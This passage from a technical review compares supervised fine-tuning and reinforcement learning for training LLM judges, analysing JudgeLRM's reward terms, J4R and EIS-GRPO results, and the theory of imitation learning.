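None of the five categories lists Wolfram Alpha, a tool for solving mathematical problems, among its apps, although its questions are probably the closest in the set to reasoning tasks. Chen and colleagues report the 35 Wolfram Alpha pairs separately. The untrained model judged 16 of them correctly, the SFT judge 17, and JudgeLRM-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, 21. These results fit their claim, but JudgeLRM-7B beat the SFT judge by only four pairs.

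### Gains from reinforcement learning

The gains from reinforcement learning also shrink as reasoning demand rises, though less steeply than those from SFT. A line through the last column of the table has a slope of −0.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.26. Some of the difficulty seems to come from the categories rather than the training method, since a limit specific to SFT should not reduce the gains from reinforcement learning in this way.

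The trend in JudgeLRM-7B's advantage over the SFT judge is much better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view than the trend in SFT gains. JudgeLRM-7B has no advantage in the office category, but its advantage grows steadily with the share of reasoning pairs and reaches 4.5 points in entertainment. The slope is 0.20 and $R^2$ is 0.95, and the calculation used above gives a p-value of about 0.005. Chen and colleagues call the 0.20 a correlation coefficient and say the comparison is with the untrained model, but their figures show that it is the slope of the advantage over the SFT judge.

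Every category lies within half a point of the line, but chance must have contributed to this close fit. Even if exactly one judge were right on only 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 3 points in the smaller categories. The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the two judges were trained to write different kinds of output.

### How JudgeLRM earns its reward

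JudgeLRM reads a question and two responses, writes its reasoning in one marked section, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10 in another. Chen and colleagues trained it with GRPO for one pass through the JudgeLM training set, without any SFT first. The reference scores are GPT-4's, which Zhu and colleagues had collected. The reward is the sum of four terms:

$$r = R_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{relation}} + r_{\text{absolute}} + r_{\text{confidence}}$$

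The format term is 1 if the sections are in order, −0.5 if a score falls outside the range, and −1 for severe errors. The relation term is 2 if the judge prefers the same response as GPT-4, or calls a tie when GPT-4 does, and −1.5 otherwise. The absolute term is 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, and 0.6 if the preference is right and the two scores are off by at most 2 points in total. The confidence term adds 0.2 if the preference is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

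Suppose GPT-4 gave the two responses 3 and 8.

| Judge's scores | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 and 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 8 and 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Most of the reward depends on preferring the right response. The confidence term, however, rewards exaggerating the difference between the two responses, so scores of 2 and 9 earn more than scores of 4 and 8, even though 4 and 8 are closer to GPT-4's scores. The format point soon stops mattering because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels out any point that every output earns.

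No term in the reward depends on the content of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding its length, adding 0.2 for more than 120 tokens and a penalty for reaching the length limit. Agreement with human labels on PandaLM stayed at 78.3%, but F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3. Removing the absolute and confidence terms lowered agreement to 75.8% and F1 to 70.4.

### Results on the two test sets

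The next table gives agreement, the share of verdicts that match the labels. Agreement is a safer measure than F1 here because the published F1 scores for the JudgeLM test mix two ways of averaging.

| Starting model | Test set and labels | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | JudgeLM, by GPT-4 | 72.3% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PandaLM, by people | 68.5% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
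| Qwen2.5-7B | JudgeLM, by GPT-4 | 76.9% | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PandaLM, by people | 64.0% | 73.6% | 78.3% |

On PandaLM, the 7B judge agrees with people 4.7 points more often after reinforcement learning than after SFT. That is about 47 of the 999 pairs, too many to attribute to chance. On the JudgeLM test, whose labels come from the same source as the training data, the two methods score nearly the same. Reinforcement learning's advantage thus appears mainly when the questions and the source of the labels change. This pattern is clearest in the 3B models, where SFT raised agreement with GPT-4 by 11.3 points but agreement with people by only 2.1, while reinforcement learning raised them by 11.4 and 9.2.

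Ties account for part of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also scored the judges without the tied pairs, counting any verdict of a tie as a vote for the first response. This raises the untrained 7B model to 74.5% and JudgeLRM-7B to 83.6%, cutting the gain from 14.3 points to 9.1. They don't report this score for the SFT judge, so the effect of ties on its deficit is unknown.

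JudgeLRM-7B does about as well on PandaLM as DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, with slightly lower agreement (78.3% against 78.7%) and a higher F1 (75.1 against 72.5). The claim that JudgeLRM-3B beats GPT-4 means less, because GPT-4's score of 66.5% is copied from an earlier paper and is for an old version of the model. Chen and colleagues first posted their work in March 2025 and added 4B, 8B and 14B judges in a later revision. They report there that the 7B, 8B and 14B versions all beat DeepSeek-R1 by more than 2% in F1.

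Reinforcement learning also made the judge less sensitive to the order of responses. When the two responses in a JudgeLM pair were swapped, JudgeLRM-7B kept its verdict 84.5% of the time, up from 77.1% for the untrained model. Its bias toward the first response fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while its bias toward the second stayed at about 10%. The gap between the two biases therefore grew from 3.0 to 4.7 points, although Chen and colleagues call the result more balanced.

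### Scores before reasons

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the two judges write in different orders. JudgeLRM reasons before giving its scores, but the SFT judge gives its scores first in the one output that Chen and colleagues print. For the study notes on American history, the SFT judge scores the responses 5 and 5, then explains that both are relevant and accurate. JudgeLRM-7B works through each response, identifies that one gives the country's founding year as 1775, and then scores them 2 and 9. All three annotators preferred the second response.

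The SFT judge, like PandaLM, gives its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. The experiment therefore changes both the training method and whether the judge can reason before it decides. Reasoning first could account for some or all of the 4.7 points. Jayarao and colleagues found that explicit reasoning makes small Qwen3 models better judges. If reasoning first helps most on pairs that require reasoning, JudgeLRM's advantage would grow with the share of such pairs even if SFT and reinforcement learning were equally good at teaching judgment. To separate the effect of reasoning first from that of the training method, Chen and colleagues would have needed an SFT judge trained on texts that put the reasoning before the verdict.

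### JudgeLRM on harder tests

Xu and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues tested JudgeLRM on only two benchmarks, neither of which focuses on reasoning. Xu and colleagues ran JudgeLRM-7B on three that do, and compared its consistent accuracy with that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from.

| Test | Before training | JudgeLRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38.9% | 33.7% |
| PPE Correctness (three parts) | 38.6% | 31.4% |
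| ReasoningJudgeBench | 30.2% | 11.9% |

JudgeLRM did worse than its starting model on all three. It did better on the programming questions in JudgeBench, scoring 47.6% against 35.7%, though on only 42 pairs. Xu and colleagues warn that its output had systematic formatting faults, which probably explain part of the drop. On the multi-hop questions in ReasoningJudgeBench it scored 5.5%, far below what guessing would give, so something other than poor reasoning must be involved. Prompt length may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues limited training prompts to 1,024 tokens, and a hard question with two full solutions can easily be longer.

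These results undermine JudgeLRM as evidence that reinforcement learning on ordinary judging data produces a good judge of difficult reasoning. They don't show that SFT would have done better, because Xu and colleagues did not test Chen and colleagues' SFT judge. They also don't count against reinforcement learning in general, since a judge that Xu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model scored 52.3% on JudgeBench.

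### Transfer beyond the training task

Researchers had already found that SFT judges could do well on their own test sets and poorly elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early judges on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of responses, and the first version of Prometheus to score single responses. Auto-J, which was trained on human preference data, could do both. The first two test columns below give accuracy on pairs, and the last gives the Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores for single responses.

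| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Fine-tuned judges did worst when the form of the task changed. Prometheus beat GPT-4 at scoring single responses but did very poorly at choosing between two. When Huang and colleagues had it score each response separately and compared the scores, its accuracy on the JudgeLM test rose from 24.6% to 54.2%. The judges coped better with moving between two pairwise tests, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

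Polished responses also easily misled the judges. LLMBar, another benchmark, includes adversarial pairs in which the response that fails to follow the instruction is more fluent or detailed. On its four adversarial sets, the judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

A result more relevant to JudgeLRM comes from Huang and colleagues, who told the judges to explain before deciding. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the format they had learned, and their accuracy barely changed. GPT-3.5 explained first, and its accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.0%. At least for JudgeLM and PandaLM, SFT on texts that start with the verdict had made it hard to prompt them to reason before the verdict.

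Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. They trained two versions of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, on the same data, one to write out judgments and the other to output only a class or score. They also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that cannot write text. In that order, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test, and 72.4%, 70.9% and 72.3% on PandaLM's. Their verdicts were also much more similar to one another than to GPT-4's. Being able to write apparently added almost nothing on these two tests, but it did matter on Auto-J's, where the Vicuna judge that wrote out its judgments scored 47.6% and DeBERTa only 31.7%.

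The classifier theory fits some other results less well. When Huang and colleagues replaced Auto-J's usual prompt with one about safety, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 71.8% to 86.9%, so it could still follow new instructions to some extent. They also compared the judges with GPT-4, a far stronger model, rather than with the models the judges were fine-tuned from, so the preference for fluent but wrong answers could have existed before fine-tuning.

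Transfer was more mixed in later experiments with stronger starting models. The 7B SFT judge that Chen and colleagues trained on GPT-4's scores improved by 9.6 points on PandaLM's human labels, so its training carried over to another test of the same form. Reinforcement learning can also make a judge worse outside its training task. When Xu and colleagues used it to train CompassJudger-7B on reasoning pairs, the model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of safety and helpfulness and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long-form answers, though it rose slightly on summaries. The same training improved the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three, by 4 to 12 points. How much a judge loses outside its training task seems to depend on how well the starting model already did there, as well as on the training method.

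## Theoretical reasons why imitation may fail to teach judgment

Chen and colleagues' SFT judge differed from JudgeLRM in several ways, so we cannot tell from its lower scores what went wrong. Researchers have proposed four explanations: a judge that writes only a verdict has no room to reason, a long critique outweighs the verdict during training, the judge trains on text unlike what it would write itself, and the judge learns its teacher's mistakes. These explanations apply to different kinds of SFT and call for different remedies.

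### No room for intermediate steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If the first token is the verdict, the judge has to check a whole derivation, perhaps ten steps long, with only the computation for that token. A judge that writes a critique first can record the result of each check and use it in the next one. Label-only SFT can make the immediate verdict more accurate, but it cannot give the judge more steps of computation before the verdict.

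If this is the main problem, label-only judges should fall further behind as the number of dependent steps grows. Reinforcement learning should not help much if the judge still has to answer in one token. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation, since thinking helped far more on reasoning pairs than on safety.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models that solve problems instead of judging them. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematical solutions with long reasoning, and another on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, leaving a step-by-step summary and an answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained on the full texts scored 66.0%, while the one trained on the summaries scored 17.0%, only slightly above the 14.7% the base model scored without fine-tuning. Both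 were trained by SFT, so the difference came from the texts.

A judge that did just as well when it gave its verdict first would be evidence against this explanation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports a similar result for open-ended questions in medicine, science and research. When judges' scores were used to train other models, judges that wrote the verdict before the critique produced the best models in 12 of 16 settings, possibly because a weak judge's mistaken critique makes its verdict worse. This result concerns how useful the scores are for training, not how accurate they are on problems with known answers. But it suggests that writing a critique first helps only if the critique is reliable.

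### One verdict token among hundreds

Distilled SFT lets the judge reason before giving a verdict, but the loss gives that verdict little weight. The SFT loss has one term for each token, so a one-token verdict after a 300-token critique supplies one of 301 terms. A critique of that length is realistic, since the judge that Xu and colleagues trained in *J4R* writes about 270 tokens per judgment. Suppose the critique tokens have an average loss of 0.5 and the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The verdict then accounts for less than half a percent of the total loss. A judge could reduce its loss a great deal by learning the teacher's phrasing while its verdicts stayed at chance.

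Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model to read playing cards from an image and then do arithmetic with them, and found that more SFT made it worse at recognizing the cards. They suspected a similar problem, that the model was overfitting to the many reasoning tokens and neglecting the few that named the cards, but they did not test this.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which did train judges, raises the related concern that SFT may make wrong judgments more likely along with right ones. It proposes DPO as a remedy.

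If training gives the verdict too little weight, adding examples that contain only a verdict should help, and longer critiques should make the problem worse. *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu et al.) both added verdict-only examples.

However, the 1-in-301 figure probably exaggerates the problem. Once a critique has stated that a response didn't try $k = 8$, the verdict is almost certain, so there is little left to learn at that token. The difficult part was finding the omission, which happened earlier in the judgment. GRPO also spreads its signal over the whole judgment, because it gives every token the same advantage. But phrasing that has no effect on the verdict is equally common in right and wrong judgments, so GRPO's updates to it cancel out on average, while SFT still trains the model to copy it.

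### Learning from another model's text

During distilled SFT, the judge learns to predict each token from the teacher's earlier tokens, but in use it must continue its own text, including any mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in programs that learned to drive a simulated car or play a video game by copying an expert.

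Let a task have $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the learner acts differently from the expert in situations the expert reaches. If $J(\hat\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, it may face situations absent from its training data and incur the maximum loss at every step, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives an expected added loss of at most $T^2\epsilon$.

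If $\epsilon$ is instead the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with length. When a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

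With 300 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 90, while the linear bound with $u = 1$ allows 0.3. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors do compound, and its formula gives about 37 mistakes for these numbers, because each mistake in effect reverses every later output until another mistake reverses them back. Their solution, DAgger, is to let the learner act, have the expert give the action it would have taken in each situation, and add those answers to the training data. For a judge, this would mean having the teacher continue the judge's own half-written critiques.

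The quadratic bound overstates the danger for judges when only the verdict counts. It assumes that every step can add to the loss, but here the total loss is at most 1, so the same argument gives a bound of $T\epsilon$, which is already linear in $T$.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weaken the argument further. They prove that with the log loss, which SFT uses, the imitation error for a given number of demonstrations need not grow with length. The proof assumes that the total reward is bounded, that the learner uses the same weights at every step, and that it can represent the expert's behavior. Under these conditions, training on situations the learner itself reaches has no general advantage. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with length. For judges, the most doubtful assumption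 is that the learner can represent the expert's behavior, since a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to reproduce the behavior of one with 70 billion.

If off-policy text is the problem, a judge should learn more from its own correct critiques than from equally good ones by a teacher. In *TRACT* (2025), a judge fine-tuned on GPT-4's reasoning predicted scores less accurately from its own reasoning than from GPT-4's. After another round of training, on reasoning the fine-tuned judge had written, the gap in accuracy between training reasoning and new reasoning nearly closed. This fits the theory, but GPT-4's reasoning may also have been better, which would explain the first gap equally well.

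### The teacher's mistakes

A judge that imitates its teacher perfectly will make all the teacher's mistakes. In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues blame this limit and off-policy text for the drop in accuracy they saw after distilled SFT.

Imitation strictly limits a student to its teacher's accuracy only when the teacher's mistakes are systematic. If a teacher gives the right verdict on each pair of responses 80% of the time and errs at random, a student that learns these probabilities exactly and picks the likelier verdict will always be right. But if the teacher always prefers the more polished response, the student will learn to do the same.

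Filtering critiques by known labels leaves only correct verdicts, however weak the teacher is. The teacher still limits the quality of the reasoning and the range of problems, since a pair that it always misjudges yields no examples. A student that outperformed its teacher after training on unfiltered critiques with systematic errors would count against this explanation, but one that did so after filtering would not.

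Reinforcement learning can have the same problem if its labels are wrong. JudgeLRM's labels came from GPT-4, so training would have rewarded the model for repeating GPT-4's systematic mistakes.

### Comparing the gradients

SFT on a judge's own correct judgments is much closer to reinforcement learning than their names suggest. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the judge writes judgment $y$ for input $x$, and let $C$ be the set of judgments that end in the correct verdict. The chance of a correct verdict is $p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

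$$\nabla p = \sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 follows this gradient on average.

In rejection-sampling SFT, the judge writes $N$ judgments and the developer keeps one correct judgment at random. A given correct judgment $y$ is then the one kept with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/p$, so the average SFT gradient is

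$$\sum_{y \in C} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{p}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p$$

An input with no correct sample contributes nothing. The chance of at least one correct sample is $1-(1-p)^N$, a factor that *ANCORA* (2026) also includes, so the full expression is

$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla \log p = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p$$

With $N = 1$, the fraction equals 1 and the two methods have identical gradients. With more samples, the gradient for each input keeps its direction and only its weight changes. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result and a similar one for GRPO, whose weight approaches $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. The table shows the weight that multiplies $\nabla p$.

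| Chance of a correct verdict | 0/1 reward | SFT, best case of 4 samples | SFT, unlimited samples | GRPO, large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.44 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.33 |

SFT gives more weight to inputs where the judge's probability $p$ of being correct is low, and GRPO gives more weight to inputs where $p$ is near 0 or 1. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer either weighting to the plain reward. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the SFT weighting with results from mathematics, where a method that approximates $\nabla \log p$ needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time than GRPO. Neither work tested judges. The choice may matter less in pairwise judging, because a judge that does no worse than guessing has $p \ge 0.5$, so the SFT weight, $1/p$, varies only between 1 and 2.

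GRPO also directly lowers the probability of wrong judgments, but this difference is smaller than it looks, because probabilities sum to 1 and raising the correct judgments lowers the wrong ones anyway. Subtracting the group's mean reward has little effect on the average update and mainly reduces noise.

The match holds only for the first step, after which ordinary SFT becomes off-policy. Sampling again after each round of SFT restores the match.

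Distilled SFT differs from the start because the teacher sets the weights in the gradient. If the teacher writes judgments with probability $q(y \mid x)$, the average gradient is $\sum_y q(y \mid x) \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A step in this direction can make the judge sound more like the teacher without raising $p$. The source of the training text may therefore matter more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

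Both methods can also reinforce unsound reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and this problem is worse in judging than in mathematics. Suppose half of a judge's critiques are sound, and that sound critiques lead to the correct verdict 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. Only 64% of the critiques with correct verdicts are then sound. If unsound reasoning reached the correct answer only 5% of the time, as it might on an open-ended mathematical problem, the share would be 95%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding answers alone still favors sound reasoning. That holds in this example too, but the signal is much weaker when there are only two possible verdicts.

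### Does SFT memorize?

Many claims about SFT judges draw on a wider debate about whether SFT teaches skills that transfer to new tasks. The main studies in that debate tested models on games, navigation, mathematics and code, but not on judging.

Chu and colleagues started the debate with experiments on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In a card game where the model had to make 24 from four cards, they trained it with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested it with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, they trained it with compass directions, then tested it with "left" and "right". SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint and used equal computation. The table gives success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation, all under the new rules.

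| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the model was probably still answering in compass directions. Similarly, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept giving their verdicts first when told to explain first. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed in the card game without some SFT beforehand, because the untrained model's answers were too disorganized to score.

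*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes such failures to training with a single fixed prompt. Varying the instructions let SFT models follow new ones, and adding written reasoning helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the puzzles tested.

Ren and colleagues point to short training as a possible cause of poor generalization. In their experiments, performance outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level. They also compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000, which gives the same number of updates. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score was 44.1% before training, 46.8% after the single pass, and 59.9% after the eight passes. Xu and colleagues trained the SFT judge in *J4R* for only one pass, so undertraining may have contributed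 to its poor results, although short critiques are probably easier to learn than long reasoning and may need less training.

Training on a set of lower-quality solutions reduced the GPQA-Diamond score to 38.4%. Training on long reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that earlier comparisons gave SFT far less data than reinforcement learning. In the paper's own setup, reinforcement learning used eight solutions per problem and SFT only one. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics and tested on 12 other reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one solution per problem scored lower. Giving SFT as many solutions as reinforcement learning had correct ones, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Matching the total number, about 138,000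 including wrong ones, closed it.

The experiment also compared sources of training text. Solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning taught more transferable skills than solutions from Qwen3-14B, a stronger outside model. This supports the view that a model learns more easily from text close to its own. With the full amount of data, a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better still, and beat reinforcement learning. This does not show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because most of the text in that mixture came from a model trained by reinforcement learning.

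Some of these scores may measure formatting more than reasoning. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what random guessing would score, even though most questions have ten options. It must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do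 not seem to explain the original models' success, since 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that one of them solved had at least one correct chain of reasoning.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by training on its reasoning, solved more problems than its starting model however many attempts both were allowed. A teacher's text can therefore extend the range of problems a student can solve as well as limit it, and a weak judge may need a teacher for problems on which its own samples are almost never right. Whether reinforcement learning can also take a model beyond its starting abilities is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can if the training follows a curriculum.

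To repeat this test on judges, researchers would have to check whether the critiques were sound as well as count correct verdicts. A judge that guesses at random between two responses has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

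## Experiments comparing reinforcement learning with imitation on the same data

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether reinforcement learning makes better judges than imitation by training the same starting model both ways on the same pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning usually produced the better judge, but in the most direct comparison it mainly made the judge more consistent. The teams also rarely tested the strongest forms of supervised fine-tuning.

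### One judge trained in four ways

Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison while developing J4R, a judge for reasoning problems. Every training run started from CompassJudger-7B and used about 10,000 pairs of responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response. The responses came from three Qwen and Llama models answering problems in mathematics and logical reading comprehension.

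Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the teacher for distilled SFT and DPO, and wrote 20 judgments of each pair. For each pair, the team trained the SFT judge on one judgment with the correct verdict, and the DPO judge on a correct judgment and an incorrect one. When all 20 verdicts were right or all 20 were wrong, the team trained on the verdict alone. GRPO needs no teacher, so the GRPO judge learned from its own judgments, 32 for each pair. EIS-GRPO is the team's variant of GRPO, designed to make a judge less sensitive to the order of the responses.

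The ordinary accuracies in the table follow from the consistent accuracy and consistency that Xu and colleagues report, assuming every judgment ends in a readable verdict.

| Training | JudgeBench, consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, ordinary accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.1% | 64.7% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
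| Distilled SFT | 42.9% | 61.4% | 33.0% | 54.4% |
| DPO | 46.6% | 62.4% | 38.8% | 54.0% |
| GRPO | 52.0% | 65.3% | 41.3% | 53.6% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 66.3% | 45.0% | 54.8% |

Measured by consistent accuracy, SFT made the judge worse on both tests: it got 22 fewer of the 350 pairs right on JudgeBench and 70 fewer of the 1,483 on ReasoningJudgeBench. The standard error of such a change is roughly the square root of the number of pairs that exactly one of the two judges got right. The JudgeBench drop could be chance if there were more than about 126 such pairs, or 36% of the test. The ReasoningJudgeBench drop is unlikely to be chance, because it would be $70/\sqrt{559+489}$, or about 2.2 standard errors, even if the two judges had never been right on the same pair. This calculation covers only the choice of test pairs, and a second training run might have turned out differently.

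Ordinary accuracy changed much less. On ReasoningJudgeBench, all five judges are right 53% to 55% of the time, and the SFT judge is slightly ahead of the judge it started from. The judges differed more in how often their verdict depended on the order of the responses, which happened on 31% of pairs before training, 43% after SFT and 19% after EIS-GRPO.

Xu and colleagues treat inconsistency as a sign of guessing, so they count greater consistency as a real improvement in judgment. But a judge can also become consistent by always preferring, say, the longer response. EIS-GRPO raised the share of ReasoningJudgeBench pairs that the judge got right in both orders by 7 points, but also raised the share it got wrong in both orders from 31% to 35%. A developer who shows the judge each pair only once would see almost no difference in how often it is right. The advantage of reinforcement learning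 is slightly larger on JudgeBench, where GRPO beats SFT by 4 points of ordinary accuracy. Starting from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EIS-GRPO also raised ordinary accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench from about 51% to 55%.

SFT had several disadvantages in this experiment. Its teacher was barely a better judge than its student, with a consistent accuracy of 38.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench against the student's 37.7%. CompassJudger-7B had already been through SFT, so a second round on another model's writing may have disrupted what it had learned. The SFT judge was also trained on only about 10,000 judgments, while GRPO scored about 320,000 in one pass through the same pairs. Hou and colleagues found that a similar imbalance explained most of SFT's deficit in mathematics.

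The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times higher for SFT than for EIS-GRPO and twenty times higher than for DPO. Xu and colleagues used common settings for SFT and DPO, but a lower rate might have done less damage. Most importantly, they did not try SFT on the judge's own correct judgments, where the first update has almost the same direction as in reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that copying a mediocre teacher can harm a judge, but not that SFT can't teach judgment.

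### How EIS-GRPO uses both orders

EIS-GRPO stands for Equivalent Initial State GRPO. The initial state is the prompt, and two prompts are equivalent if they differ only in ways that should not affect the verdict. For a pairwise judge, for example, two prompts are equivalent if they present the same pair of responses in opposite orders.

Training on one pair takes four steps. First, a program makes two prompts, one with the better response in position A and one with it in position B. The judge then writes 16 judgments for each prompt. Each judgment earns 1 point for the right verdict and gains or loses half a point for formatting. Finally, each judgment receives the sum of two advantages:

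$$A_{i,o} = \frac{r_{i,o} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{both orders}})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{\text{both orders}})} + \frac{r_{i,o} - \operatorname{mean}(r_{o})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{o})}$$

Here $r_{i,o}$ is the reward of judgment $i$ in order $o$. The first term compares it with the rewards of all 32 judgments, and the second with those of the 16 written for the same order. The update then changes the probability of each judgment given the prompt the judge saw. The prompt matters because the correct letter is A for one prompt and B for the other.

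A judge that always answers "A" in the correct format would earn 1.5 on all 16 judgments when the better response comes first, and 0.5 on all 16 when it comes second. Because the rewards are identical within each order, the second term is zero, and the judge would learn nothing under plain GRPO. Across both orders the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first term gives +1 to each right judgment and −1 to each wrong one. Making "A" more likely everywhere would help in one order and hurt equally in the other, so the update favors basing the verdict on the content of the responses. The signal is still poor, because the judge has written no correct judgment in the second order for training to reinforce.

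To see what the second term adds in a less extreme case, suppose the judge is right 12 times out of 16 in one order and 4 times out of 16 in the other, with all its formatting correct.

| Judgment | Across both orders | Within its order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the easier order | +1 | +0.58 | +1.58 |
| Wrong, in the easier order | −1 | −1.73 | −2.73 |
| Right, in the harder order | +1 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
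| Wrong, in the harder order | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |

With only the first term, a correct judgment receives the same credit in both orders. Adding the second term gives more credit to correct judgments in the harder order, where they are rarer.

Xu and colleagues tested the first term alone, and the judge's scores did not change from 49.1% on JudgeBench and 38.0% on ReasoningJudgeBench. They attribute this to rare successes in a hard order getting too little credit when they are compared with many successes from the other order. This would explain slow learning, but it's harder to see why the judge didn't improve at all, since the mean that GRPO subtracts has little effect on the average update.

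They also tried adding the reversed copy of every pair to the training set as a separate example. With plain GRPO and twice the training time, this judge scored 51.7% on JudgeBench and 42.0% on ReasoningJudgeBench, about the same as when it saw each pair in only one order. Showing the judge both orders was not enough to match EIS-GRPO, which scored 56.9% and 45.0%.

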